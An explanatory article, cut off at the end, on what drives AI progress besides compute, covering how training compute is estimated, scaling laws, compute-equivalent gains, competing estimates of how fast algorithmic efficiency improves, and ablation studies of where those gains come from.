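# What Drives AI Progress Besides Compute: Algorithms, Talent and Natural Resources

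## What are the inputs to AI progress, and how are they compared?

AI progress is growth in the range and difficulty of the tasks that AI systems can perform. Researchers usually trace it to three technical inputs: compute (the processing power developers devote to a system), data (the material the system learns from) and algorithms (the procedures by which it learns). *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) calls these the "AI triad" and adds that developers need skilled people for all three.

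Compute gets most of the attention because it has grown so much. The Perceptron Mark I, a neural network from 1957, could tell whether a card was marked on the left or the right. According to *4 Charts That Show Why AI Progress Is Unlikely to Slow Down* (Henshall, 2023), it learned from six examples, and its training took around 700,000 arithmetic operations. Training OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, took an estimated 21 septillion (2.1 × 10^25). But a perceptron trained with that much compute still couldn't do what GPT-4 does, so something other than compute also improved. Measuring how much it contributed requires a unit that covers both.

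### Counting training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as adding or multiplying two decimal numbers. A training run of 10^25 FLOP performs ten million billion billion operations.

Many developers do not publish the figure, so outsiders estimate it. For a language model the usual shortcut needs only two numbers. One is the count of parameters, N, the adjustable values inside the network. The other is the count of training tokens, D, the words and word fragments that the model processes as it learns to predict what comes next. Then:

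C ≈ 6 × N × D

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) explains where the 6 comes from. When a token passes forward through the network, each parameter is used in two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards through the network to find out how each parameter should change takes about twice as many operations, which adds four more. The shortcut leaves out some smaller terms, such as part of the computation that relates each token to the others around it. If the developer goes through the same data more than once, the tokens are counted again on each pass.

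Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. At six FLOP per parameter per token, that comes to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the same figure that *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives.

Many newer models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a few of the network's many sub-networks. For these models, the formula should include only the parameters active for each token. The Chinese company DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that its V4-Pro model has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. The formula then gives about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 1.6 trillion parameters would give a figure more than thirty times too high.

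The other way to estimate training compute is to multiply the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the fraction of that speed they achieved in practice. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a large database of AI models, applies this method to ImageGPT, an OpenAI model from 2020, on its methods page, *Estimation*. Training took about 2,500 days of chip time on a processor with a peak of 125 trillion operations per second. At an assumed 30 percent of peak, the total is 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Large runs typically achieve 30 to 50 percent, so this assumption introduces some error, but missing facts introduce more. Epoch AI's 90 percent range is a factor of three either way for its firmest estimates and about thirty-one either way for its loosest. GPT-4 is among the loosest because its estimate rests on secondhand reports of the hardware and the length of the run.

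### Where a model's compute goes

Developers spend compute at several stages, and "training compute" can mean more or less depending on which stages the count includes.

Pre-training is the initial training on a very large collection of text, in which the model learns to predict the next token. It gives the model most of its general knowledge. Post-training is all the training that follows. Developers use it to teach the model to follow instructions and use tools. It now also includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. The figure of 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V4-Pro covers only pre-training.

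Inference compute is the computation used to run the finished model. It can partly substitute for training compute, because a model often does better when it writes out a longer chain of reasoning before answering. For example, DeepSeek found that its smaller V4-Flash model, with 13 billion active parameters, achieved results comparable to V4-Pro's on reasoning tasks when given a larger allowance for reasoning. It still trailed V4-Pro on tests of knowledge, where longer reasoning helps little if the model never learned the fact.

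Distillation means training a model (the student) on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher). An early example is DistilBERT, a compressed version of Google's language model BERT. Epoch AI reports in its Gradient Updates newsletter that DistilBERT kept 97 percent of BERT's capabilities with 40 percent fewer parameters and about 3 percent of the training compute. Analysts normally count only the student's compute and leave out the teacher's, which is much larger, so the student's efficiency appears to come from better methods alone. Developers can also use distillation within a single project. For DeepSeek-V4, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics and coding, then distilled them into one general model.

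### What a scaling law says

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, that predicts a model's performance from the resources that went into it. Performance is usually measured by loss, which is lower when the model is better at predicting the next token in text it has not seen.

Kaplan and colleagues trained many language models of different sizes and found that loss fell along smooth curves as parameters, data or compute grew, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. When developers allocate compute well, loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is the amount of compute. Doubling compute therefore lowers the loss by only about 3 percent, a tenfold increase lowers it by about 11 percent, and halving it would take roughly a million times as much compute. Such a power law is only a local fit. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep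 learning theory, warns against reading it as a universal theorem because the slope can differ from one experimental regime to another.

Scaling laws also tell developers how to divide a budget between a bigger model and more data, and here the first answer turned out to be wrong. For a tenfold larger budget, Kaplan and colleagues recommended a model 5.5 times bigger and only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and concluded that the two should grow equally, by a little over three times each. They put the difference down partly to a detail of the earlier experiments, which used the same training length and the same schedule of learning rates for every model and so undersold what smaller amounts of data could do. Their own fit has the form:

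L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even an ideal model would have, since text can't be predicted perfectly. The A term is the penalty for having too few parameters, and the B term is the penalty for too little data. A, B, α and β are fitted constants. Increasing only N, the number of parameters, shrinks the A term but leaves the B term unchanged.

Hoffmann and colleagues then tested the prediction against DeepMind's Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. They used the same compute to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size, on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent and Gopher 60.0. The models also differed in a few smaller ways, including the optimiser (the rule for updating parameters), but most of the gain came from dividing the compute better between parameters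 and tokens. This is one of the field's clearest examples of a better method improving results at fixed compute.

Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb, but it is optimal only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses. Developers often have other goals. A small model is cheaper to run, so training it far past that ratio can be worthwhile if many people will use it. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, one of the open models whose compute *UberWeb* (2026) estimates, is an extreme example of this.

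| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter | 6 × N × D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1 | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10^23 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 4,500 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 670 | 9.7 × 10^24 |
| Llama 3 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 | 3.8 × 10^25 |

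Hoffmann and colleagues give Gopher and Chinchilla a budget of 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP each, so the shortcut's estimates for both models are within about 13 percent of that figure.

### Measuring better methods in units of compute

Chinchilla beat Gopher by 7.6 points on one test. Is that a lot? Points on one test do not convert into points on another, and neither converts into chips. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, get around this by translating improvements into a common currency, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which an old method's training compute would have to grow to match a new method. The calculation goes like this:

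1. Train a model by the old method with compute C and measure its performance.
2. Train a model with the same compute C, add the new method, and measure the better performance.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that the old method would need to reach that better performance.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Toolformer is typical of the post-training improvements covered in one survey. Its developers taught a 6.7-billion-parameter model to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools, with roughly 0.1 percent of the compute used to pre-train it. Toolformer outperformed GPT-3 on benchmarks of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about time. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain on those benchmarks was equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold.

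A compute-equivalent gain doesn't mean much unless the task is specified. InstructGPT, OpenAI's early method for training a model to follow instructions, had a compute-equivalent gain above 3,900 at following instructions but no gain on many other language benchmarks. More pre-training compute tends to help on nearly all tasks, whereas a new method may help on only one. The individual figures are also rough, because Davidson and colleagues took their data from other people's papers and ran no experiments of their own.

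Epoch AI defines the effective compute of a training run as its training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better methods. Suppose a new method halves the compute needed for a given capability, so that its compute-equivalent gain is 2. A run of 10^25 FLOP then has an effective compute of 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The chips still perform 10^25 operations, but the model is as capable as one trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP using the old method. If the developer also triples the real compute, to 3 × 10^25 FLOP, effective compute rises to 6 × 10^25 FLOP.

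Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the training compute needed for a given capability. The name is slightly misleading, because the measure also includes gains from better data and training methods. Multiplying compute by algorithmic efficiency is also a simplification, because it assumes that a method reduces the compute needed by the same factor in small and large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence that some of the largest gains grow with scale. If so, the contributions of compute and algorithms are not fully separate.

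### The inputs behind the inputs

Compute, algorithms and data directly affect what a model can do. Other inputs act indirectly. Researchers matter mainly because they produce better algorithms and data. Sastry and colleagues point out that the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, came from people working with amounts of data and compute similar to those already available. Electricity, water and minerals matter because they are needed to make, run and cool the chips that provide compute. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, draws 700 watts. Epoch AI's method multiplies that by 1.82 to account for the rest of the server and by 1.08 for cooling and other losses in the building, so ten thousand H100s need about 14 megawatts.

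Putting inputs from both levels in one list and giving each a share of progress counts the same progress twice. Suppose a developer's effective compute grows twelvefold, from four times the training compute and methods three times as efficient. Because the factors multiply, the natural way to divide the credit is by logarithms, which gives compute 56 percent and methods 44 percent. But electricity can reasonably be credited with the 56 percent, since the additional chips could not have run without additional power, and researchers with the 44 percent, since they found the better methods. A table listing compute, methods, electricity and researchers would therefore add up to 200 percent.

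Dividing the 56 percent between chips and electricity does not fix the table. Removing either one would eliminate the whole fourfold increase, so neither can be credited with a particular part of it. Researchers pose a different problem because they also design the chips and keep the clusters running, so the compute figure already includes some of their contribution. For inputs at this second level, it makes more sense to ask how compute or methods would change if the input were scarcer.

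### Frontier progress and catch-up progress

A better training method reduces the compute needed to reach an existing capability, which is catch-up progress. It may also let the largest training run anyone can afford reach a capability that no model had before, which is frontier progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates algorithmic progress both as less compute for a fixed capability and as more capability for a fixed compute budget. A gain at a fixed budget is frontier progress only if the resulting model surpasses the best existing model.

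Many improvements both reduce the compute needed to reach existing capabilities and raise the capabilities that a given amount of compute can produce. Distillation mostly does the first, because the student model needs a stronger teacher to learn from. If the largest run so far used 10^25 FLOP, distillation can make it possible to reproduce the resulting abilities with much less compute, but Epoch AI notes that it does not give anyone higher abilities from the same 10^25 FLOP. A rapid fall in the compute needed to match last year's capabilities is therefore weak evidence about how fast the best models are improving.

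The comparison matters in practice because some laws use training compute to decide which models to regulate. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed under the EU's AI Act to match the most advanced models, and the Commission must adjust that threshold when technological developments require it. If better methods make it possible to reach dangerous capabilities with less compute, a fixed threshold will miss models it was meant to cover. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that regulators would then have to lower it.

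## How fast does the compute needed for a given capability fall?

Estimates of the speed of algorithmic progress vary widely. *The Closing Window* cites a range from 3× to 60× a year, where 3× means that a developer needs a third as much training compute as a year earlier to reach the same capability. The difference compounds over time. At 3× a year, a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP after three years, about two-thirds of what DeepMind used to train Gopher. At 60× a year, it would take 4.6 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of Gopher's training compute.

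Some researchers give a halving time instead of a yearly factor. The yearly factor is 2 raised to the power of 12 divided by the halving time in months. If the compute needed halves every 8 months, it falls by a factor of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, each year. A halving time of 2 months gives a yearly factor of 64.

Nearly all the figures come from either drawing a line through the models that reach a given capability with the least compute, or fitting a formula to a whole collection of models. Both methods need each model's release date, its training compute and some measure of its capability.

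### Drawing a line through the cheapest models

The line-drawing method works like this:

1. Choose a capability level, such as a narrow band of scores on a benchmark.
2. Find the first model that reached it, and note its release date and training compute.
3. Move forward in time, keeping each later model that reached the same level with less compute than any model before it.
4. Plot the logarithm of compute against release date for these record-setters and fit a straight line. Its slope gives the yearly rate.

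If the first model to reach a given capability took 10^25 FLOP, and the models that set new lows for compute one and two years later took 2 × 10^24 and 4 × 10^23, the compute needed falls by a factor of 5 each year.

The result depends heavily on the benchmark and threshold chosen in step 1. In 2020 Hernandez and Brown applied an early version of this method to image recognition and found that efficiency doubled every 16 months. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* showed that such results can vary by around a factor of ten depending on those choices. If the threshold is easy, old methods could have reached it with a little more compute, so newer methods look unimportant. With a hard threshold, newer methods seem to account for almost all the progress, because old ones might have needed an astronomical amount of compute to reach it.

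Language models show the same spread. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combines scores from 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, on which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. As a check on its main results, the paper also draws lines through the models that used the least compute in each of ten overlapping bands of that scale. The compute needed fell 400-fold a year in the band from 1.2 to 1.5, but only halved each year in the band from 2.0 to 2.3. The median across the bands was about a 10-fold fall a year.

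Each band contains between 6 and 12 models, and only the record-setters determine the line, so one unusual model can greatly change its slope. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. A line through those two points would show compute falling fivefold every month, or about 240-million-fold a year, which is implausible. The gap arose because OpenAI was getting more out of its compute than xAI was, not because the compute needed had fallen that much in a month.

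The highest widely cited figure, 60× a year, also comes from drawing trend lines. It appears in Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published in December 2025 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. Scher took Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and measured capability with an index from the firm Artificial Analysis, which averages scores on ten benchmarks. He drew a trend line for each of several capability levels, using models released between 2023 and 2025. The median slope was 16× a year. The 60× figure is a weighted average of the slopes (taken in logarithms), with weights that Scher chose by judgement.

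One of those levels had a slope of about 30,000× a year. Leaving it out brings the weighted average down to about 25×, so the median of 16× seems the safer summary of these data. Scher's own overall guess was 20×, with an 80 percent interval from 2× to 200×. As his title indicates, this is a rate of catch-up, so a model trained with little compute counts even if its developer used a stronger model's outputs as training data.

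### Fitting a formula to all the models

A line through record-setters ignores most of the available models. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used 231 of them, published between 2012 and 2023, and measured each one's loss on standard collections of text. They started from the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues and assumed that better methods make each parameter (N) and each training token (D) worth more as the years pass:

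N_eff = N × e^(α′(Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × e^(β′(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year of publication, Y₀ is a reference year, and α′ and β′ are the yearly rates of improvement. A model with a billion parameters therefore performs like a larger model from the reference year. Putting these effective quantities into the original formula gives a scaling law that includes time:

L = E + (A/N^α) × e^(−α_year(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β) × e^(−β_year(Y − Y₀))

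Here α_year and β_year describe how quickly the penalties for too few parameters and too little data shrink over time when model and dataset size are held fixed. The rates of improvement are α′ = α_year/α and β′ = β_year/β, the benefit of waiting a year divided by the benefit of scaling up.

A computer finds the constants that best fit the 231 models, and the halving times follow from them. Since training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, savings on parameters and on data multiply, and the halving times combine as:

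1/T_C = 1/T_N + 1/T_D

If the parameters needed halved every 24 months and the data needed halved every 12, for instance, the compute needed would halve every 8.

Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed for a given capability halves every 8.4 months (95 percent confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3). That is a 2.7× reduction a year (1.8× to 6.3×). They usually round the halving time to 8 months, which gives 2.8× a year, and other writers round that to 3×. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites the same study for its figure of 2× to 6× a year.

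The interval understates the uncertainty because it assumes the chosen formula is correct. Many of the roughly 90 candidate formulas fitted almost equally well. Pooling the ten best gives nearly the same central estimate, 7.8 months, but an interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months, which is equivalent to 1.6× to 256× a year. After an update to the data, Epoch AI put the interval for the study at 1.5× to 64×.

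For image recognition, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that the formula-fitting approach gives a halving time of 9 months, with an interval from 4 to 25 months. Hernandez and Brown's lines gave 16 months.

The 2.8× figure is best read as a description of the past. It covers only pre-training, ends in 2023 and concerns how well models predict text, not what they can do. The formula also cannot distinguish better training data from better use of the same data. Ho and colleagues were wary of compounding their result over long periods. From 2014 to 2023, it implies a 22,000-fold gain, but they never directly observed even a 10,000-fold gain in their data.

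### Estimates that include newer models

Loss on old text collections says little about the coding and reasoning that developers now care about, so later work uses benchmarks. The main estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, from December 2025, relates a model's capability C to its training compute F:

C = k × ln F + b

The constant k is the return to compute, and b is the quality of the model's methods and data. The calculation first finds k from families of models that share a training recipe and differ mainly in size, so that better methods can't be the reason the larger ones do better. Three families had enough data, Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, and their average k was 0.168. The calculation then uses that k to work out b for every other model and measures how fast b rose among the most capable ones, which was 0.297 a year. To get the same improvement from compute alone,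 a developer would have had to multiply compute by e^(0.297/0.168) each year, which gives an estimate of about 6× a year.

The estimated rate depends on k, a slope fitted to four models in each family. The rate is 4× using the value of k from LLaMA 2 and 20× using the value from LLaMA 3.1. Including the statistical error for each family widens the range to between 1× (no progress) and 50×.

Other reasonable choices change the estimate just as much. Calculating k from all models at once, instead of within families, gives 2.7× or 3.5×, depending on whether one follows the most capable models or those with the best methods. According to the paper, this version is biased downwards because newer models have both more compute and better methods, so the pooled slope for compute includes some of the effect of better methods. Yet a simple regression on compute and release date gives 20×, with an interval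 from 7× to 40×. All these estimates come from one paper and one collection of benchmark scores.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, measured capability differently. They used the time horizon devised by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. It is the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Their reasoning fits in one line:

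growth in time horizon = s × (growth in compute + growth in efficiency)

All the growth rates are logarithmic, and s is the return to compute. The estimate of s, based on models of different sizes in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, is 0.454, which means that ten times the compute lengthens the time horizon almost threefold.

Round numbers give a rough estimate of the efficiency term. Between 2019 and 2025, time horizons doubled about every seven months, or grew 3.3× a year. With s at 0.454, that requires effective compute to have grown about 14× a year. If actual training compute grew 4× a year, better methods must account for the remaining 3.4×. Using the real data for each model, Whitfill and colleagues estimated 3.5× a year, with a 95 percent interval from about 2× to 37×.

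*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this kind of calculation to the way economists estimate productivity growth. They take the growth in output, subtract what extra labour and capital can explain, and call the remainder productivity. Algorithmic progress is also usually estimated as a remainder, so the estimate includes any error in the return to compute and anything else that raised scores.

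| Source | Models and measure | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2012–2023, loss on text | 2.7× | 1.8× to 6.3× (95% interval) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 2019–2025, time horizon | 3.5× | 2× to 37× (95% interval) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, formula | 38 benchmarks combined | 6× | 1× to 50× (across model families) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, lines | 38 benchmarks combined | 10× (median) | 2× to 400× (across capability bands) |
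| MIRI, lines | 2023–2025, ten-benchmark index | 16× (median) or 60× (weighted average) | 2× to 200× (author's 80% interval around 20×) |

### The gain from reasoning models

Post-training probably explains part of the difference between the older and newer figures. Ho and colleagues deliberately left it out, and it changed a great deal in late 2024, when OpenAI released o1, the first of the "reasoning models". Developers train these models by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering.

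In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated the gain from reasoning training. They used a curve relating pre-training compute to benchmark scores for OpenAI's GPT models to estimate o1's compute-equivalent gain over GPT-4o, the model o1 was probably built on. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the gain was about 9×. Across several mathematics and science benchmarks, and a similar pair of Claude models from Anthropic, gains ranged from 1× to 100×, centred on roughly 10×. The reasoning training probably added less than 20 percent to the training compute.

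Only part of this gain is a saving in training. For the Claude pair, about half of it came from letting the model think longer when it answered, which made it produce 10 to 20 times as much text. The gain also depends on the task. Epoch AI found essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks it checked.

The 10× gain from reasoning models is a single jump, not a yearly rate, but it has a large effect on any estimate that covers only a short period. Spread over two years of data, it looks like 3.2× a year. Multiplying that by the older rate of 2.8× gives about 9× a year. So on benchmarks where reasoning helps, a study of 2023 to 2025 could find a rate several times the historical one even if pre-training had improved no faster than before.

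### Why the estimates disagree

The basic problem is a shortage of data. When developers keep their training compute secret, analyses omit important models or rely on rough guesses of their compute. Very few benchmarks stay useful long enough to show a trend over several years, because a test can no longer rank models once most of them score near the maximum. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* addresses this by linking many short-lived tests, but it assumes that a single number can describe a model's capability.

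Estimates based on a single family of models can also be skewed. Whitfill and colleagues point out that Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same body of text, so the larger models have more parameters but no more data. Adding only parameters improves a model less than using the same compute to increase both parameters and data. This makes compute look less useful and attributes more of the progress to better methods. It may partly explain why Llama 3.1 produces such a high rate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which reports the figure as suspect but doesn't explain it.

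Tuning to benchmarks could inflate the newer estimates. If developers train with particular tests in mind, scores rise faster than general ability does, and the excess is mistaken for efficiency. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tested for this by comparing benchmarks that leading developers report in their own publications with benchmarks they don't. Models came out 0.12 units more capable on the reported ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Even if the difference is real, with k at 0.168 it is worth about as much as a doubling of training compute, so it would exaggerate the efficiency gain from an untuned old model to a tuned new one by a one-time factor of about two. The test can't detect tuning that affects both groups of benchmarks equally, such as a general emphasis on short problems with checkable answers.

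Post-training causes errors in both directions when estimating progress. A study that measures only pre-training loss misses the gains from post-training and so underestimates overall progress. Benchmark scores capture those gains, but studies that use them usually leave out the compute spent on post-training because developers rarely publish it. This makes new models appear to need less compute than they did. Leaving out inference compute has the same effect when a model that reasons at length is compared with one that answers at once.

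### Do better developers also use more compute?

Another weakness of Ho and colleagues' formula could be more serious than any of these. It treats the quality of methods as depending only on the date, as if all developers in a given year were equally good. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argued that this can greatly bias the result, because developers choose how much compute and data to use partly based on how good their methods are.

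To see why, ignore the parameter term and the irreducible loss E. Taking logarithms, the formula becomes:

ln L = ln B − β × ln D − β_year × (Y − Y₀)

The rate of progress is the ratio β_year/β, where β is the return to more data, so an error in estimating β also distorts the rate. If the developers with the best methods also gather the most data, perhaps because both take strong engineering, the estimate of β will include the effect of their better methods. That makes the estimate of β too high and the estimated rate of progress too low.

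The opposite is also possible. A developer with excellent methods might stop at a modest amount of data because it is already ahead, while a weaker rival makes up for poor methods with a huge dataset. Data then appears less useful than it is, so the estimate of β is too low and the estimated rate of progress is too high.

It isn't obvious which of these happened, but Whitfill found a hint in the estimates of β. Experiments that vary the data while holding the methods fixed give a β of around 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' fit gives around 0.04. If selection accounts for the whole difference, their growth rate is about nine times too high. Correcting for this would lengthen the halving time in the headline result from 8.4 months to more than six years and lower the yearly factor from 2.7× to about 1.1×.

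Whitfill also simulated the problem using the dataset sizes and dates from the original study. He set the true growth rate of data efficiency at 45 percent a year and varied the correlation between method quality and data. The formula gave an estimate of 16.5 percent a year when the correlation was +0.5 and 93 percent a year when it was −0.5.

The ninefold correction is probably too large. Whitfill calls it a first-pass argument and notes that the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the scale of the models in their dataset. The newer studies are also less exposed to the problem. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* and Whitfill's own paper with Snodin and Becker both measure the return to compute within families of models that share a recipe, and they still found 6× and 3.5×, respectively. Their trends over time depend on which developers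 are in the sample, so some bias remains. Whitfill would prefer experiments in which researchers, not market conditions, decide how much compute each method gets.

### A best guess of 10× a year

Anson Ho, who was lead author on both the 2024 study and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI in February 2026. He called Whitfill's criticism potentially devastating and the evidence as a whole shoddy. His best guess was still that the training compute needed for a given capability, counting post-training, falls by a factor of about 10 each year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50, though he said the numbers might change from one day to the next. His estimate is still the latest overall one among the work that Epoch AI lists on its page *AI software progress*.

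Ho believes in rapid progress because quite different approaches point to it. One simple comparison avoids most of the statistics. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from 2025, took about the same training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 and scores far higher on the MMLU exam questions. Using the relationship between pre-training compute and MMLU scores in older GPT models, Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed for a given score fell by between 2× and 5× a year, or between about 30-fold and 3,000-fold over five years. This comparison has flaws too, since it rests on one pair of models and one benchmark, and gpt-oss-20b can reason before it answers, which GPT-3 could not. But the result is hard to reconcile with a rate as low as 1.1× a year.

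Prices provide a check that doesn't rely on estimates of training compute. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost of running a model at a given level of benchmark performance fell by 5× to 10× a year. The fall was about 3× a year after restricting the data to open models, to limit the effect of competition on prices, and removing the decline in hardware costs. On GPQA Diamond the figure was 3.22×, with a 90 percent interval from 1.54× to 6.75×. Developers can also lower running costs by training small models far past the Chinchilla ratio. The result therefore supports the idea that efficiency is improving severalfold a year, but it is weak evidence of the rate for training.

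Several of these numbers are close to 3× or 4× a year, including a guess of about 4× by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) disputes that progress follows a steady exponential. It argues that many gains are optimisations for a particular chip or model size, each with a limit, and that changes such as reinforcement learning don't really count as "efficiency". If that is right, the rate measured over one period is a poor guide to the rate in the next.

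For now, the best range to use depends on the purpose. The 2× to 6× in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes pre-training up to 2023 and is probably too low for overall progress since then. Scher's 16× to 60× is more relevant to how quickly others can reproduce an existing capability, because it allows for learning from stronger models, though its upper end depends on a few extreme slopes. Ho's 10× lies between the two, but he found it hard to reconcile with how models have changed. At 10× a year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, even though the two designs are fairly similar.

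## Where do the efficiency gains come from?

A millionfold gain in efficiency between two fairly similar designs could have several explanations. Researchers may have found many small improvements that multiplied together, a few improvements may have been worth far more than they first appeared, or better training data may have accounted for most of the gain. These explanations are hard to tell apart by observing only finished models, so Hans Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, rebuilt older methods and measured how much extra compute those methods need. They were trying to explain the 22,000-fold gain over roughly a decade that Ho and colleagues' formula implies.

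### Putting old parts back into a new model

Gundlach and colleagues began with a small modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters. For each innovation, they put the older component back, retrained the model and compared how much compute the two versions needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every altered model could reach.

The gains were modest. The largest, 1.87×, came from normalising signals (rescaling them to a workable range) before each layer of the network instead of after it. The AdamW optimiser gained 1.67× over plain stochastic gradient descent, an older rule for updating parameters. Rotary encoding, a newer way to represent each token's position in the text, gained 1.44×. A newer activation function, the simple formula that each layer applies to its signals, gained 1.17×. Changing how the learning rate falls during training made less than 5 percent difference.

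Multiplying these figures together overstates their combined effect. When the team put four old components back at once, the model needed 1.33 times as much compute as the modern one, rather than the 3.55 times implied by the separate results. They then compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the design that Transformers replaced. The measured gain was 7.9×, while the product of the single gains was 21.7×. They attribute the difference to how well the parts of a modern model suit one another. A Model T engine would probably run worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, so swapping it in would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

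Some innovations are hard to test in such small models, so the team took estimates from other research: about 2× for mixture-of-experts designs, 3× for better datasets and 1.6× for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplied by the measured 7.9×, these give about 76×, which leaves a factor of about 290 unexplained. Using the inflated 21.7× instead of 7.9× would still leave a factor of about 100.

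### Gains that grow with compute

The small models could have missed gains that appear only in larger ones. A scale-dependent innovation is a new method whose efficiency gain grows with the amount of training compute. To look for such innovations, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers in a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to each family:

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

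L is the loss, C is training compute, and 1.9 is the estimated loss that no model could avoid. The exponent α describes how fast the rest of the loss falls as compute grows. It was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for a Transformer with older components and 0.093 for the modern Transformer. The exponent therefore rose a lot with the switch from LSTMs to Transformers and barely changed with years of refinements to the Transformer.

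A plausible reason for the difference is that an LSTM processes text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward, whereas a Transformer lets each token draw directly on all the earlier ones.

The gain from switching follows from the two curves. If a Transformer reaches some loss with compute C, setting the curves equal gives the compute an LSTM would need for the same loss. Dividing that by C gives:

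gain ∝ C^(α_Transformer/α_LSTM − 1)

With exponents of 0.093 and 0.067, the Transformer's advantage grows as C^0.39, or about 2.4× for every tenfold increase in compute. On the fitted curves, that advantage is about 6× at 10^15 FLOP and would be in the thousands at 10^22 FLOP.

The other scale-dependent change was Hoffmann and colleagues' correction to the balance between model size and data. The team calculated this gain from the published scaling laws and ran no new models. At 10^20 FLOP, the old and new recipes perform almost equally well. Above that, the gap widens because, with the old recipe, too much compute goes to parameters and too little to data.

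Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which the team took as the compute level for 2023, gives these totals:

| Change | Efficiency gain | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Corrected ratio of model size to data | 3.7× | 16% |
| Innovations treated as independent of scale | 2.6× | 12% |
| All changes | 3,360× | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes make up 88 percent of the total, and a factor of about 6.5 remains between 3,360× and 22,000×.

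Developers working at smaller scales gained much less. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, a 2026 follow-up by Gundlach, estimates a total efficiency gain of about 155× for models trained with 10^18 FLOP. At 10^16 FLOP, the gain could be only 20×, less than the 32× hardware gain that Moore's law would have delivered in ten years.

### How one invention can look like years of progress

Scale dependence also changes what a measured rate of progress means. Suppose researchers invent method B to replace method A and then invent nothing else. B is four times as efficient as A at 10^20 FLOP, and its advantage doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. Developers increase their compute tenfold every year. (All these numbers are invented.)

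| Year | Compute used with B | Compute A would need | Gain over A |
|---|---|---|---|
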